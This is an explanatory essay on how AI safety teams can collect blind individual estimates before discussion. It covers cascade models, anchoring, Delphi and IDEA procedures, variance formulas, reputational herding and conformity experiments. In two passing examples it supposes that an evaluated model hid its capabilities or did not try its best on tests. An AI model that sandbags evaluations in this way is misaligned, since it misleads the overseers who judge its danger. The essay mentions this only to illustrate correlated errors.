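# Collecting independent judgments before group discussion in AI safety research

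## Independent judgment, cascades and the five procedures

People who assess the risks of AI systems often face questions that measurement can't yet settle, and they usually answer them in groups. For example, a company's safety team may have to judge whether a new model is dangerous, or a committee may have to decide which research to fund. Collecting independent judgments means getting a private answer from each group member before the members hear one another. The idea is much older than AI safety, and researchers at the RAND Corporation in California were building procedures around it in the early 1950s.

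Suppose eleven people at an AI company meet to estimate how likely it is that their next model will pass a danger threshold, such as being able to give real help to someone building a biological weapon. The head of the team speaks first and says 10%. The second person had written down 40% before the meeting, but she knows that the head has seen more of the test results, so she says 15%. The third has now heard two low estimates from sensible people. By the time the eleventh person speaks, the group's estimate seems to combine eleven judgments but may rest on what one or two people knew.

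Different things could have happened to the second person, and they call for different remedies. She may have learned something from the head's answer and sensibly changed her mind. She may have kept her view but not wanted to contradict her boss. Or the number 10 may simply have stuck in her mind.

### How a cascade starts

The first possibility is the most surprising because it can occur even when nobody is timid or confused. *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) showed that people who reason correctly can still lose most of what they collectively know by watching each other. The paper called this an informational cascade, in which a series of people each follow earlier public choices regardless of their own evidence. *A Simple Model of Herd Behavior* (Banerjee, 1992) reached much the same conclusion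 from a somewhat different model.

Teachers usually explain cascades with two urns. One holds two red balls and one blue, and the other holds two blue and one red. A fair coin flip decides which urn is used. People take turns drawing a ball, looking at it privately, putting it back and announcing which urn they think it came from. Everyone hears the announcements. The color of a drawn ball matches the urn's majority color two times in three. Everyone wants to guess correctly, and anyone whose evidence is evenly balanced chooses the urn whose majority color matches their own ball.

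Suppose the urn is in fact the mostly blue one.

1. The first person announces the color of their ball, since they have nothing else to go on.
2. The second person does the same. If their ball matches the first announcement, the choice is obvious. If it doesn't, the two balls cancel out and they go with their own. Either way the listeners can work out what both people drew.
3. Now say both announced red, and the third person draws blue. Each ball doubles the odds in favor of its color, so two reds against one blue leave the odds at 2 to 1 for red. The third person says "red." They would also have said "red" with a red ball in hand, so the announcement carries no information.
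4. The fourth person knows this, and is therefore exactly where the third person was. So is everyone after.

The chance of ending up in the wrong place follows from the first two draws. Both are misleading with probability 1/3 × 1/3 = 1/9, and the group locks on to the wrong urn. Both are right with probability 4/9, and it locks on to the right one. They disagree with the remaining probability of 4/9, a step that lecture slides from the University of Toronto also work through; then the evidence cancels and the third person starts afresh. If W is the chance of a wrong cascade, then

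W = 1/9 + (4/9) × W, which gives W = 1/5.

People who vote publicly in a long queue therefore settle on the wrong urn 20% of the time. With eleven people, the majority is wrong 20.2% of the time. The rate is slightly higher because in some queues no cascade has started by the tenth vote.

If the same eleven people instead write down their guesses before anyone speaks, a majority vote uses the information from all eleven balls, though each ball is no more reliable than before. The majority is wrong only if five or fewer of the balls were blue. The chance of exactly k blue balls is C(11, k) × (2/3)^k × (1/3)^(11−k), where C(11, k) is the number of ways to choose k people out of eleven. Adding this up from k = 0 to k = 5 gives a 12.2% chance that the majority is wrong.

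The gap grows with the size of the group. With three people, both methods are wrong 26% of the time. With five, the blind vote is wrong 21% of the time and the queue 23%. With twenty-one, the blind vote is wrong about 6% of the time and the queue 20%. In the model, then, a very small team loses little by speaking in turn, but a large panel loses most of the accuracy it would gain from its size.

The 20% figure also depends on how ties are broken. Bikhchandani and colleagues had undecided people toss a coin, so the second person's announcement reveals less about their own judgment. Under that rule, the group settles on the wrong answer about 29% of the time.

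Letting the most senior person speak first can make a group less accurate. *Information Cascades and Social Learning*, a later review by Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues (2021), considers a first speaker who is slightly better informed than the rest. If, say, the head of the team is right 70% of the time and everyone else 67%, the second person should defer even with contrary evidence, and so should all the others. The whole group is then wrong 30% of the time, which is worse than if the head had known no more than anybody else. As an old remedy, the review mentions voting in inverse order of seniority, as judges did in the Sanhedrin, the high court of ancient Israel. Some US Navy courts still do something similar.

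There are two reasons to expect cascades to do less damage in a real meeting than in the urn model. First, the urn model allows only two answers. According to the 2021 review, cascades can disappear when people choose from a fine enough scale, because each answer then still reveals a little of the speaker's evidence. The second person in the safety meeting said 15% rather than 10%, and an attentive listener could have learned something from that. However, the listener would need to know how much weight she gave the head, and the final decision to release or hold back a model is often a yes or no. Second, people may rely on their own evidence more than the model assumes. Huck and Oechssler (1999), in *Informational cascades in the laboratory*, found that the simple rule of following one's own signal explained their subjects' choices much better than correct probabilistic reasoning did.

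### Conformity pressure, anchoring and hindsight

A cascade can happen even among people who would be happy to disagree. Under conformity pressure, by contrast, the second person still believes 40% but says 15% because disagreeing would harm her in some way. The 1992 cascade paper treats the two as rival explanations of uniform behavior and describes a difference that could in principle be observed. Uniformity enforced by sanctions is rigid and tends to become more so the longer it lasts. A cascade is fragile because everyone in it knows that it rests on very little information, so one new piece of public evidence can reverse it.

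The difference matters for choosing a remedy. Anonymous answers make it easier to disagree, but they don't prevent a cascade, because players in the urn game can be swayed by earlier guesses without knowing who made them.

People who have just seen a number tend to anchor on it, starting from it and adjusting too little, even when it is plainly irrelevant. Bonnie Wintle and colleagues describe the standard demonstration in their chapter of Sutherland's *Transforming Conservation* (2022). The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman rigged a roulette wheel to stop at 10 or 65, then asked people what percentage of UN member countries are in Africa. Those who saw 10 guessed 25% on average, and those who saw 65 guessed 45%. A figure from the head of the team can surely sway people's estimates too.

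Because of hindsight bias, people tend to think they expected a test's result once they know it. This makes it hard to learn whose judgment was good.

### Three things called independence

In arguments about group judgment the word "independent" covers at least three separate conditions, and a group can meet one while failing the others.

Judgments can be independent in three senses. In the procedural sense, each person answers without seeing the other answers. A judgment made this way is called a blind estimate, and this is the only kind of independence that a meeting rule can guarantee. In the statistical sense, the members' errors are uncorrelated, so if one person's estimate is too low, that is no reason to expect the next person's to be too low. In the evidential sense, the members have looked at different evidence.

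The blind vote in the urn game meets all three conditions, since nobody hears another guess before writing and everyone draws their own ball. Now let all eleven people look in private at the same single ball instead. Their written votes are as blind as before. They are also unanimous, and wrong one time in three, which is worse than the cascade. A safety team whose members have all read the same evaluation report is in something like this position, and sealing their answers will not help much. Nor does separate evidence guarantee uncorrelated errors. Two researchers can run entirely different tests and both assume, wrongly, that the model was trying its best on them. (How much correlated errors cost a group is a matter for formulas, which come with the theory of averaging.)

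Giving up procedural independence can be harmless if people see each other's evidence. The 2021 review compares a queue in which people hear only their predecessors' choices with one in which they see the evidence too. If everybody in the urn game puts their ball on the table, the eleventh person knows all eleven draws and is wrong 12% of the time, the same as the blind majority. The harm comes from hearing conclusions without the grounds for them, and a discussion in which people lay out their evidence can be very useful. For this reason, most of the procedures below are meant to collect blind answers before discussion.

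### One's own impression and the view after deferring

Even a blind estimate can reflect other people's opinions. The second person in the meeting may have known for months what her boss thinks about biological risk. When she is asked for a number in private, should she take her boss's view into account or set it aside?

She can honestly give either of two answers. Her own impression is what she would conclude from her own evidence and reasoning if she set aside what others believe. Her deferring view is what she believes after also giving weight to informed people's disagreement with her. The 2021 review similarly distinguishes a "private belief," based only on a person's own signal, from a "social belief," based only on what the person has learned from others. The deferring view combines both.

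If a researcher has to act alone, the view she reaches after deferring to others is the one to use, but pooling such views causes double counting. If the head's figure is 10% and four colleagues each have an impression of 40%, the average of the five impressions is 34%. If each colleague then defers two thirds of the way to the head, their figures drop to 20% and the average falls to 18%. Nobody has learned anything about the model; the average fell because the head's opinion now influences all five figures. A form with only the question "what is your probability?" will collect a mix of impressions and deferring views, and whoever averages them cannot tell which is which. Asking for the impression, or for both numbers, adds one line to the form.

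### What each procedure hides

Five procedures recur in writing and practice on this subject. They differ in what they keep from whom, and for how long.

| Procedure | What stays hidden | From whom | Until when | Main threat addressed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blind first estimates | All answers | The other members | Everyone has answered | Cascades, anchoring |
| Delphi rounds | Names throughout; answers in round one | The other panelists, but not the organizers | Names for good; answers until the summary of each round | Conformity pressure; cascades in round one |
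| Credences recorded in advance | The outcome | The person estimating | The test or event is over | Hindsight |
| Assigned red team | Usually nothing | – | – | Conformity pressure |
| Anonymous poll | Who gave which answer | Colleagues, sometimes the organizer too | For good | Conformity pressure |

**Blind first estimates** are the simplest procedure. Someone writes the question precisely enough that everyone interprets it the same way. Each member writes down a number and perhaps a reason, and a facilitator collects the answers and shows them all at once before discussion begins. After comparing questionnaires with structured discussions at RAND, Dalkey (1967) argued in *Delphi* that the discussion groups would have done better to open with anonymous guesses and take the median. The procedure is weakest after the answers are shown. If they carry names, the pressure to conform returns because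 the member who wrote 40% has to defend it in front of the head who wrote 10%.

Two established meeting formats build on a blind start and try to deal with this. In one, the nominal group technique, members first write their answers or ideas in silence. They then take turns presenting one item each while a facilitator lists the items where everyone can see them. The group then discusses the items, mainly to clarify them. Finally, each member votes on or ranks the items in private, and the facilitator adds up the votes. The silent writing protects against cascades and the private vote against pressure, but everyone learns who proposed what during the presentations.

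The IDEA protocol (Investigate, Discuss, Estimate, Aggregate) is a method for estimating quantities and probabilities. Hemming's *The IDEA Protocol and performance weighting for expert elicitation* describes five steps. The organizers recruit a diverse group. Each expert investigates the problem alone and gives a private first estimate. The organizers combine these estimates and send feedback to the experts. A facilitator then leads a discussion. The experts make a second anonymous estimate, and the organizers aggregate the results mathematically. The experts don't have to reach agreement, which removes one of the usual reasons for giving way to others. The second estimates are private but no longer independent, because everyone has seen the first ones. Hemming lists Australian biosecurity officials and a CIA research project on judgment among the protocol's users.

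**Delphi rounds** go further and eliminate the meeting. RAND had studied expert prediction since its early days, at first looking for better statistical treatment of individual opinions. Dalkey (1969), in *The Delphi Method*, dates the decisive addition to 1953, when he and the mathematician Olaf Helmer introduced repeated questioning with controlled feedback. He thought the name somewhat misleading because the method had little to do with oracles. According to heise online's *Zahlen, bitte! Nuclear destruction of the USA with up to 360 bombs*, Helmer and Dalkey asked seven experts, four of them economists, how many Hiroshima-sized atomic bombs the Soviet Union would need to destroy the United States. An open account appeared only a decade later, when Dalkey and Helmer (1963), in *An Experimental Application of the DELPHI Method to the Use of Experts*, described the aim as the most reliable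 consensus of opinion that a group of experts could give.

Dalkey (1967) described a typical exercise, which starts with a questionnaire asking for numbers such as dates or probabilities. The organizers send back the median and the interquartile range (the range covering the middle half of the answers) and invite everyone to revise. In later rounds they ask people whose answers are far from the median to justify them. They summarize these reasons without names, pass them around, collect counterarguments and ask for estimates again. *Systematic Use of Expert Opinions* (Helmer-Hirschberg, 1967) describes a version with four questionnaires. The median of the last round is the group's answer.

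Dalkey intended anonymity to curb the influence of socially dominant members, and controlled feedback to reduce "noise," his word for irrelevant or redundant talk. The statistical answer was meant to spare participants the pressure to agree, so a spread of opinion in the final round was normal. RAND also physically separated participants in its experiments. A photograph published by INFORMS as *Norman C. Dalkey oversees a Delphi Experiment* shows them in separate cubicles.

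Still, only the first round is procedurally independent. From the second round on, every panelist sees the group's median and can anchor on it. Asking only the outliers to explain themselves adds a mild push toward the middle, because moving there saves writing a justification. The later estimates may well be better, but a narrower spread doesn't prove it. Delphi is also slow. *Scalable Delphi* (Lorenz and Fritz, 2026) puts a typical three-round study at three to four months, which is too long for a team deciding about a model due out next week. Delphi is loosely defined as well. *The Delphi Method* (Linstone and Turoff, 1975) required only "some degree of anonymity" and called the design of a Delphi more of an art than a science. Reporting that a study "used Delphi" therefore doesn't tell readers how much was hidden.

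**Credences recorded in advance** keep people from later remembering their predictions as more accurate than they were. A credence is the probability a person assigns to a claim. Before an experiment or evaluation runs, each member writes down a dated credence for each possible result in a place where nobody can change it later. The team compares these credences with the result when it comes in, and over many questions the record shows who tends to be right. This does not protect against cascades unless members also cannot see one another's entries. If they fill in named columns of a shared spreadsheet one after another, each person sees the earlier answers, as in the urn queue, and is also under pressure to conform.

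With an **assigned red team**, someone in charge appoints one or more people to attack the group's draft conclusion. They get the documents and some time, and the group has to answer their criticisms. In its basic form, the procedure hides nothing. (In AI companies, "red team" more often means people who try to make a model do something harmful. That produces evidence about the model, whereas here the target is the group's own reasoning.) The assignment makes disagreeing easier because the critic is only doing a job, but listeners can discount the criticism for the same reason. A red team yields no independent estimate, because its members have read the conclusion they are attacking. It might still break a cascade if it finds even one solid piece of evidence that the group had not considered.

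**Anonymous polls** remove only the names. The organizer sends out a question, people answer through a form that does not record who they are, and the organizer publishes the distribution. This is good protection for a junior researcher who thinks the model is dangerous when the boss does not. It protects against cascades only if the tally stays hidden until the last vote, which makes the answers blind estimates as well. If the tally updates live, each voter sees the earlier votes but not the reasons for them, the same condition under which the urn players went wrong. The drawback of anonymity is that when one person out of eleven answers 90%, nobody can ask what that person knows. A comment box helps a little, though colleagues in a team that small may recognize the writing.

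## What theory says private estimates can and cannot do

Averaging several people's estimates usually helps because their errors partly cancel out. If one member of a safety team guesses too high and another too low, the average falls between the two guesses, but if both guess too low for the same reason, the average is too low as well. The benefit of averaging therefore depends on how similar the members' errors are.

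### The variance of an average

Suppose n people estimate the same quantity, such as the percentage of tasks in a test that a new model will complete. Each estimate equals the true value plus an error. Each error is zero on average and has the same variance, s, which is the average squared error. Any two people's errors have correlation r. If r = 0, knowing one person's error doesn't help you predict another's, and if r = 1, the two errors are always the same.

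To find the variance of the average, start with the sum of the n errors. The n individual variances add up to ns. Each ordered pair of people adds a covariance of rs, and there are n(n − 1) such pairs, so the variance of the sum is ns + n(n − 1)rs. Averaging divides the sum by n and hence the variance by n²:

variance of the average = s(1 + (n − 1)r) / n.

If ten people with s = 1 make uncorrelated errors, their average has an error variance of 0.10, a tenth of one person's. If they have all read the same reports and this gives their errors a correlation of 0.3, the variance of the average is 0.37, even though they answer blind. Talking openly before answering might raise the correlation to 0.7, perhaps because everyone adopts a persuasive speaker's wrong assumption. If nobody becomes more accurate, the variance of the average then rises to 0.73.

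But people in a meeting also share useful evidence, such as the results of a test that the others may not have heard of. If pooling evidence cuts s to 0.4 while the correlation is still 0.7, the variance of the average is 0.29. This group is more accurate than the blind one, even though its judgments are much less independent. At a correlation of 0.7, discussion improves accuracy only if it brings s below about 0.51, which means roughly halving each person's squared error.

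| Ten people | One person's error variance | Correlation | Error variance of the average | Spread of the ten answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrelated errors | 1 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| Shared reading, blind answers | 1 | 0.3 | 0.37 | 0.63 |
| Open talk, no gain in accuracy | 1 | 0.7 | 0.73 | 0.27 |
| Open talk that pools evidence | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.29 | 0.11 |

The spread here is the expected squared distance of the answers from their own average. In every row, one person's error variance equals the error variance of the average plus the spread. An organizer who doesn't yet know the true value can see only the spread, which falls sharply after both kinds of talk, even though one kind makes the average less accurate and the other makes it more accurate. A narrow spread among blind answers is also ambiguous, because the members may all be well informed or all be making the same mistake.

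The correlations in this example are invented, but the trade-off is real. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) describes a similar trade-off in deliberation, where sharing sources makes people's judgments more alike but also gives each person more information.

Adding people helps less than one might expect. The formula can also be written as rs + (1 − r)s/n, where only the second term shrinks as the group grows. With r = 0.3 and s = 1, no panel, however large, can get below 0.3, which three or four independent people could match. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, found the upper bounds on precision "remarkably low" when sources depend on each other. Arbuzov (2026), in *Decision System Engineering*, gives the example of twelve evaluators whose biases are correlated at 0.9 because of similar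 training. Averaging their scores reduces bias only about as much as averaging 1.1 independent evaluators would. The random noise falls to 0.29 of one evaluator's, so the panel looks very consistent even though it is nearly as biased as a single member. Votes are affected similarly. According to *Odds Law* (2026), a thousand voters with a correlation of only 0.1 produce a vote share about as variable as that of ten independent voters.

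It can therefore make sense to invite someone who is less accurate but makes different mistakes. An eleventh member just like the ten who share their reading would lower the variance of the average from 0.37 to 0.36. An outsider with twice their error variance, but with errors unrelated to theirs, would lower it to 0.32. *When Is a Crowd Wise?* (Davis-Stober, Budescu and colleagues, 2014) showed that the ideal members are negatively correlated, so that one tends to be too high when another is too low. The paper also found that a simple average usually beats a randomly chosen member even when the members are biased and correlated, as it does for all four groups in the table. Since even an average of contaminated estimates is usually better than asking one person, the argument for blind estimates is that they make the average better.

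The formula leaves out any bias that everyone shares on every question. If the whole field tends to put such percentages 15 points too low, the average will also tend to be 15 points too low, however many people contribute and however carefully the organizer hides their answers.

### Moving toward the average

People who see each other's numbers often move closer together. Imagine that five people expect a model to complete 10, 20, 40, 50 and 80% of the tasks in a test. They see that the average is 40, and each moves halfway toward it, giving 25, 30, 40, 45 and 60. The average is still 40, but the gap between the highest and lowest answers has shrunk from 70 points to 35. The team now looks about twice as sure of itself to a manager reading the second set of numbers, even though it has learned nothing new about the model.

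The individual members may have gained something, however. If the model in fact completes 60% of the tasks, the average squared error of the five people falls from 1,000 to 550, while the squared error of their average stays at 400. Pilgrim and Becker (2024), in *Individuals, Crowds, and the Network Dynamics of Belief Accuracy*, proved the general rule:

change in individual error = change in the group average's error + change in variance.

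When opinions converge and their average doesn't move, members must get closer to the truth on average. This helps if the five members will make separate decisions, but not if the committee reports only the average, which hasn't changed.

The average moves only when some people have more influence than others. Suppose the person who said 10 heads the team and doesn't budge, while everyone else moves halfway toward 10. The answers become 10, 15, 25, 30 and 45. The spread halves, as before, but the average drops to 25 and the members' average squared error rises to 1,375. If the head had said 50 and held firm, the average would have risen to 45, closer to the truth. An influential member helps if their own estimate is good enough, but nobody can tell whether it is from the amount of agreement that follows.

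Unequal influence tends to help in one situation even if nobody knows who the best judge is. Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2020), in *When social influence promotes the wisdom of crowds*, pointed out that numerical guesses often have a long tail of very high values. Say five people guess that some event is 5, 8, 10, 15 and 200 years away, and the right answer is 12. The average is 47.6 because of one wild guess. If the group instead gives a third of the weight to one member picked at random and two thirds to the average, its estimate is closer to 12 in four cases out of five. In the fifth, it picks the person who said 200 and ends up at 98. Almaatouq and colleagues measure how often the group does better, and they acknowledge that this differs from its expected error. A committee worried about wild guesses can take the median instead, which is 10 here and requires no leader.

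### Why people may misreport even in private

The discussion so far has assumed that everyone answers honestly, but people also care about how their answers make them look. In *Herd Behavior and Investment*, Scharfstein and Stein (1990) modeled managers who protect their reputations by copying other managers' investments and ignoring their own information. In the model, some managers are able and others aren't, but nobody knows which, not even the managers. Able managers tend to agree because they receive real information about the same investment, while the others receive noise. If the second manager contradicts the first, observers suspect that at least one of them is incompetent, and both lose standing. If the second copies the first and the investment fails, they share the blame, as Moreno de Barreda (2011) put it in her lecture slides *Reputational Herding*.

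Ottaviani and Sørensen (2000), in a comment also titled *Herd Behavior and Investment*, showed that the model produces herding even if able managers' information isn't correlated, except in one special case. Once the first manager has made a choice, the second has reason to think that any contrary evidence of their own is a mistake, and reporting a mistake would hurt their reputation.

The same two economists then asked who should speak first in a committee. In Ottaviani and Sørensen's *Information aggregation in debate* (2001), experts state one of two opinions in turn, the truth later comes out, and each expert wants to look well informed. Imagine an expert whose evidence points the right way 70% of the time. Everyone on the committee starts out thinking there is a 20% chance that a model is dangerous, and her test suggests that it is. By Bayes' rule, the chance is now

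(0.7 × 0.2) / (0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.8) = 37%.

After seeing her test result, the expert still thinks the AI model is probably safe. If people will later judge her by whether she was right, she should say "safe." She would have said the same if the test had come out the other way, so the committee learns nothing from her answer. In the theoretical model, an expert who is right 70% of the time answers truthfully only if the shared starting belief is between 30% and 70%. This holds even if nobody has spoken before her, so she would also misreport on a sealed ballot if her name were on it.

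Asking her for a probability, such as 37%, may not fix this. Ottaviani and Sørensen note that in a version of the model with a continuous range of signals, people still send only two distinct messages in equilibrium. Real experts presumably care about things other than reputation, which should make them more candid than the model implies.

Sealed answers with names attached can lead to worse decisions than speaking in turn. Suppose the starting chance of danger is 25%, and one expert is right 80% of the time and another 70%. On a sealed ballot the weaker expert always says "safe," so the committee has only the stronger one's answer and decides correctly 80% of the time. If the stronger expert speaks first and says "dangerous," the chance of danger rises to 57%. The weaker expert then no longer loses by answering honestly, and her answer can change the decision. With the stronger expert speaking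 first, the committee is right 84.5% of the time overall.

Letting juniors speak first is an old remedy for deference, but it doesn't always work. Ottaviani and Sørensen describe four experts who are right about 63, 64, 74 and 83% of the time. If they speak in that order and the first two agree, the third risks too much by contradicting them, and the committee loses an opinion that might have changed its decision. The committee does better if the 74% expert speaks last. With five or more experts of nearly equal ability, there may be no order that brings out everything that matters, because once two of them agree, the rest go along with them.

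### What anonymity changes

An expert has no reputational reason to say "safe" against her own evidence if nobody who matters to her career can connect her with her answer. This condition is hard to meet. Delphi organizers usually know who gave which answer, and if they also hand out jobs or grants, the expert still has a motive to look good. The same is true when a manager collects blind first estimates by email.

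Anonymity also removes the incentive to contradict the majority on purpose. Ottaviani and Sørensen observe that experts competing with each other for promotion may do this in the hope of being the only one who turns out to be right, but anonymous experts can't get credit for being right.

Removing the reason to misreport doesn't give people a reason to be careful. The experts in these models care only about reputation, so they gain nothing from answering carefully when their names are removed. Anonymous answers are useful to the extent that people care about getting the decision right. Someone who wants a particular decision can abuse anonymity. A person whose real estimate is 40% but who wants to delay a release can write 90%, which raises a ten-person average by five points.

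### Premises people bring with them

Keeping answers private stops participants from influencing each other during the exercise, but it doesn't remove the influences they already shared. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists common causes that can leave even secret votes correlated, including shared evidence, concepts and methods.

Dietrich and List (2004), in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, proved that as such a jury grows, its chance of being right approaches at best the chance that the evidence isn't misleading. Suppose there is a 10% chance that an evaluation report points the wrong way, for instance because the model hid what it could do, and each reader interprets the report correctly 80% of the time. One reader is right 74% of the time, a majority of eleven is right 89% of the time, and adding more readers can't raise that above 90%.

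The same argument applies to assumptions that people picked up years ago. If ten researchers learned from the same few papers that dangerous abilities appear gradually, a blind poll will count that belief ten times. The organizer can recruit people who learned the subject from other sources, or give members different evidence to examine. Asking people to list their main assumptions along with their estimates won't make the estimates independent, but it may show that all ten depend on the same premise.

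### Predictions for experiments

Experimenters can test these models' predictions by asking people questions with known answers and recording their estimates and confidence before and after they see each other's answers. A control group should answer twice without seeing anyone else's answers, since people may revise their guesses anyway.

Discussion should narrow the spread of estimates in nearly every case, so a narrower spread doesn't help distinguish between explanations. The accuracy of the average estimate is more informative. If people see only each other's numbers and have equal influence, the average should hardly move. If some people have more influence, it should move toward their estimates, which could make it more or less accurate. It should improve most reliably when people share evidence that others lack. The average member should become more accurate more often than the group's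 average estimate does.

People's confidence should rise only as much as the accuracy of their average estimate. If they treat agreement as evidence, they will become more confident whenever their estimates move closer together, even when the average is no better or has become worse.

Hiding names should matter most when an audience will judge the participants and already leans heavily toward one answer. Strangers answering trivia questions in a laboratory have little reputation at stake, so an experiment on them could show no benefit from anonymity even if a junior researcher answering in front of her boss would benefit greatly.

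## Experiments on people who see each other's estimates

### Conformity and persuasion in the line-judging task

In the early 1950s the psychologist Solomon Asch asked students which of three lines was as long as a fourth. People working alone almost never got it wrong. But Asch sat each student among actors who had agreed to give the same wrong answer aloud on most of the trials, and the students often went along with them. The students may have doubted what they saw, or they may only have wanted to avoid standing out.

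Deutsch and Gerard (1955), in *A Study of Normative and Informational Social Influences upon Individual Judgment*, tried to separate the two explanations. They had 101 students at New York University each make two sets of 18 line judgments. In each set, the other participants seemed to agree on a wrong answer 12 times. In the face-to-face version, the student sat with three actors and everyone answered aloud. In the anonymous version, four real students sat behind partitions and answered by pressing buttons. Each saw lights that supposedly showed the other three's choices, but an assistant controlled the lights. Some students also wrote down their own answer before learning the others'. The table shows how many times out of 24 the average student gave the others' wrong answer.

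| What the student wrote down first | Face to face | Anonymous |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 7.08 | 5.92 |
| An answer on a pad, erased after each trial | – | 3.90 |
| An answer on an unsigned sheet that nobody collected | 1.67 | 1.37 |
| An answer on a signed sheet for the experimenter | 2.52 | 1.38 |
| Nothing, with a prize for the best groups | – | 12.47 |

Anonymity alone removed only about one error in six. Some students hadn't understood that nobody could identify their answers, so making this clearer might have removed more. Still, the others' answers seem to have influenced people mostly by persuading them, since people treated three other answers as evidence even on a task this easy.

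Writing an answer down first helped far more, cutting errors by about three quarters in both settings. Signing the sheet didn't help further. The erasable pad, which only the student would see, cut errors by about a third. Deutsch and Gerard suspected that students with an unsigned sheet felt as if others might read it, so part of the benefit may have come from reluctance to contradict themselves in public. This reluctance helped here because their first answers were nearly always right. When colleagues know something the writer doesn't, it could keep the writer from correcting a mistake.

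Deutsch and Gerard promised theater tickets to the five most accurate of twenty groups and counted every member's mistakes against the group. The students now had a reason to be accurate, and their answers were still anonymous, but they made more than twice as many errors as students who weren't offered a prize. Seven of the fifteen mentioned feeling an obligation to the others. Since even strangers felt this, members of a safety team with a shared deadline may well feel it too, and an anonymous poll won't necessarily free them from it.

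### Narrower estimates without a better average

Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues (2011), in *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect*, tested what happens when people see each other's estimates on harder questions, such as how many murders the authorities registered in Switzerland in 2006. In Zurich, 144 students in twelve groups of twelve sat in separate cubicles and answered each question five times. Between rounds they saw the group's average, all twelve answers or nothing, and each group answered two questions under each of these conditions. The researchers paid for every answer within 40% of the truth, and most for those within 10%, so students earned nothing for agreement itself.

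The spread of students' answers shrank sharply when they saw the others' answers and barely changed when they didn't. Seeing the answers was followed by only a slight fall in the error of the group's average, and Lorenz and colleagues attributed even this small gain to their choice of questions. Most students guessed too low, but a few guessed so high that the displayed average was much too high. Most students therefore got closer to the truth by raising their guesses toward that average.

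The truth also ended up closer to the edge of the group's range of estimates. Counting outward from the middle estimate, a range had to include about one more person on each side to contain the truth than in groups that saw no other answers. Students who saw other answers nevertheless became more confident than those who didn't. The study had only twelve groups, so a modest change in the accuracy of the average could have gone undetected.

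Farrell (2011), in *Social influence benefits the wisdom of individuals in the crowd*, objected that individual students were closer to the truth and earned more money after seeing other answers, and that their confidence rose along with their earnings. Rauhut, Lorenz and colleagues (2011), in *Reply to Farrell*, answered that convergence alone would produce such a gain, even if the group's average did not change. They added that the students had rated their confidence before learning what they had earned. They worried about an outside decision-maker who consults a group of confident experts and concludes that the truth must lie among their answers.

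Both sides accepted the data but disagreed about whether individual or group accuracy matters. Farrell's argument makes the students' extra confidence look less foolish, because their own estimates had improved.

Farrell's point holds up in other data. Pilgrim and Becker reanalyzed six experiments, including the one in Zurich, with 2,236 cases of a group answering a question. The spread of answers fell in 90% of the cases. When the group's average got worse, people who revised their answers were still more likely to improve than not, both after open discussion and after seeing numbers in a network where everyone had the same number of observers. The most accurate quarter of participants improved about as often as everyone else. But in a network built around central members, people who revised were no more likely to improve than not when the average got worse.

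People may get most of the benefit of seeing each other's estimates the first time they see them. *Modelling Influence and Opinion Evolution in Online Collective Behaviour* (2016) describes an online game in which groups of six guessed proportions over three rounds. The median error, on a scale from 0 to 100, fell from 11.9 to 10.0 after the first exchange of estimates, but only to 9.8 after the second.

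*Impact of sharing full versus averaged social information on social influence* (2021) found that people in groups of twelve followed a single average substantially more than a list of individual estimates. In Zurich, too, the truth ended up closer to the edge of the range of estimates when students saw only the average. A Delphi organizer who sends back a median therefore probably influences panelists more than one who lists all the answers.

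### Stubborn people, central people and wild guesses

Exchanging estimates can improve a group's average if the more accurate members have more influence. In *Network dynamics of social influence in the wisdom of crowds*, Becker, Brackbill and Centola (2017) randomly assigned people to 40-member networks or to a control group whose members revised their answers alone. The networks were either decentralized, with everyone's answers reaching the same number of people, or centralized, with some answers reaching far more people than others. The average tended to become more accurate in the decentralized networks but was more likely to get worse in the centralized ones.

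The decentralized groups probably improved because people who know more tend to change their estimates less, which pulls the average toward their answers. A central position gives a person influence however much they know, and people in this experiment were given that position at random.

Madirolas and de Polavieja (2015), in *Improving Collective Estimations Using Resistance to Social Influence*, suggested taking account of how strongly each person resists other people's answers. This is a good idea only when the people who resist are the knowledgeable ones.

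The results also depend on how skewed the first guesses are. When Zurich students estimated Switzerland's population density, their median guess was 130 inhabitants per square kilometer, and the true figure was 184. Their mean guess was 2,644, because a few of them were wrong by orders of magnitude. Across all six questions, the mean was closer to the truth than a student's own first guess in only 21% of cases. When Lorenz and colleagues instead averaged the logarithms of the guesses, which limits the effect of a few huge numbers, the figure rose to 77%. Such long tails are common. *Social Influence and the Collective Dynamics of Opinion Formation* (2013) found that first guesses on 84% of 32 questions were consistent with a lognormal distribution, which has a long tail of high values.

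In *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*, Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2022) used data from four experiments with 2,885 participants to test their theory that unequal influence can help when guesses have a long tail. As they predicted, groups with more unequal influence tended to do better on questions with long-tailed guesses and worse on the others. This helps explain why Becker and colleagues found centralized influence harmful while other data show it helping. Almaatouq and colleagues didn't measure influence directly in every group, but assumed that any contact between people makes influence less equal than it is in a simple average.

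### Exchanging reasons instead of numbers

The students in Zurich saw each other's estimates but not the reasoning behind them. In *The Power of Social Influence on Estimation Accuracy* (2015), Gürçay, Mellers and Baron let people discuss their estimates in an online text chat, while a control group revised theirs without any contact. The discussions made the estimates more accurate.

In *Aggregated knowledge from a small number of debates outperforms the wisdom of large crowds* (2017), Navajas, Niella and colleagues tested face-to-face discussion with 5,180 people at a TEDx event in Buenos Aires. Each person first answered eight questions alone, such as the height of the Eiffel Tower, with twenty seconds for each. They then formed groups of five and had one minute to agree on an answer to each of four of the questions, before answering all eight again alone. The main comparison used the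 280 groups, or 1,400 people, that handed in a full set of answer sheets. The average of four groups' agreed answers had 49% less error than the average of all 1,400 people's first answers.

A second chance to think doesn't explain the gain, because accuracy on the undiscussed questions improved by less than 3%. Navajas and colleagues also tested whether the groups had simply ignored wild guesses or followed their most confident member. They applied seven formulas to the members' first answers, including the median and a rule that favored stubborn people, and the groups' agreed answers were more accurate than the results of all seven. When the researchers repeated the experiment with 100 students in a laboratory and asked how the groups had reached agreement, "We shared arguments and reasoned together" got the highest rating, 7.7 out of 10.

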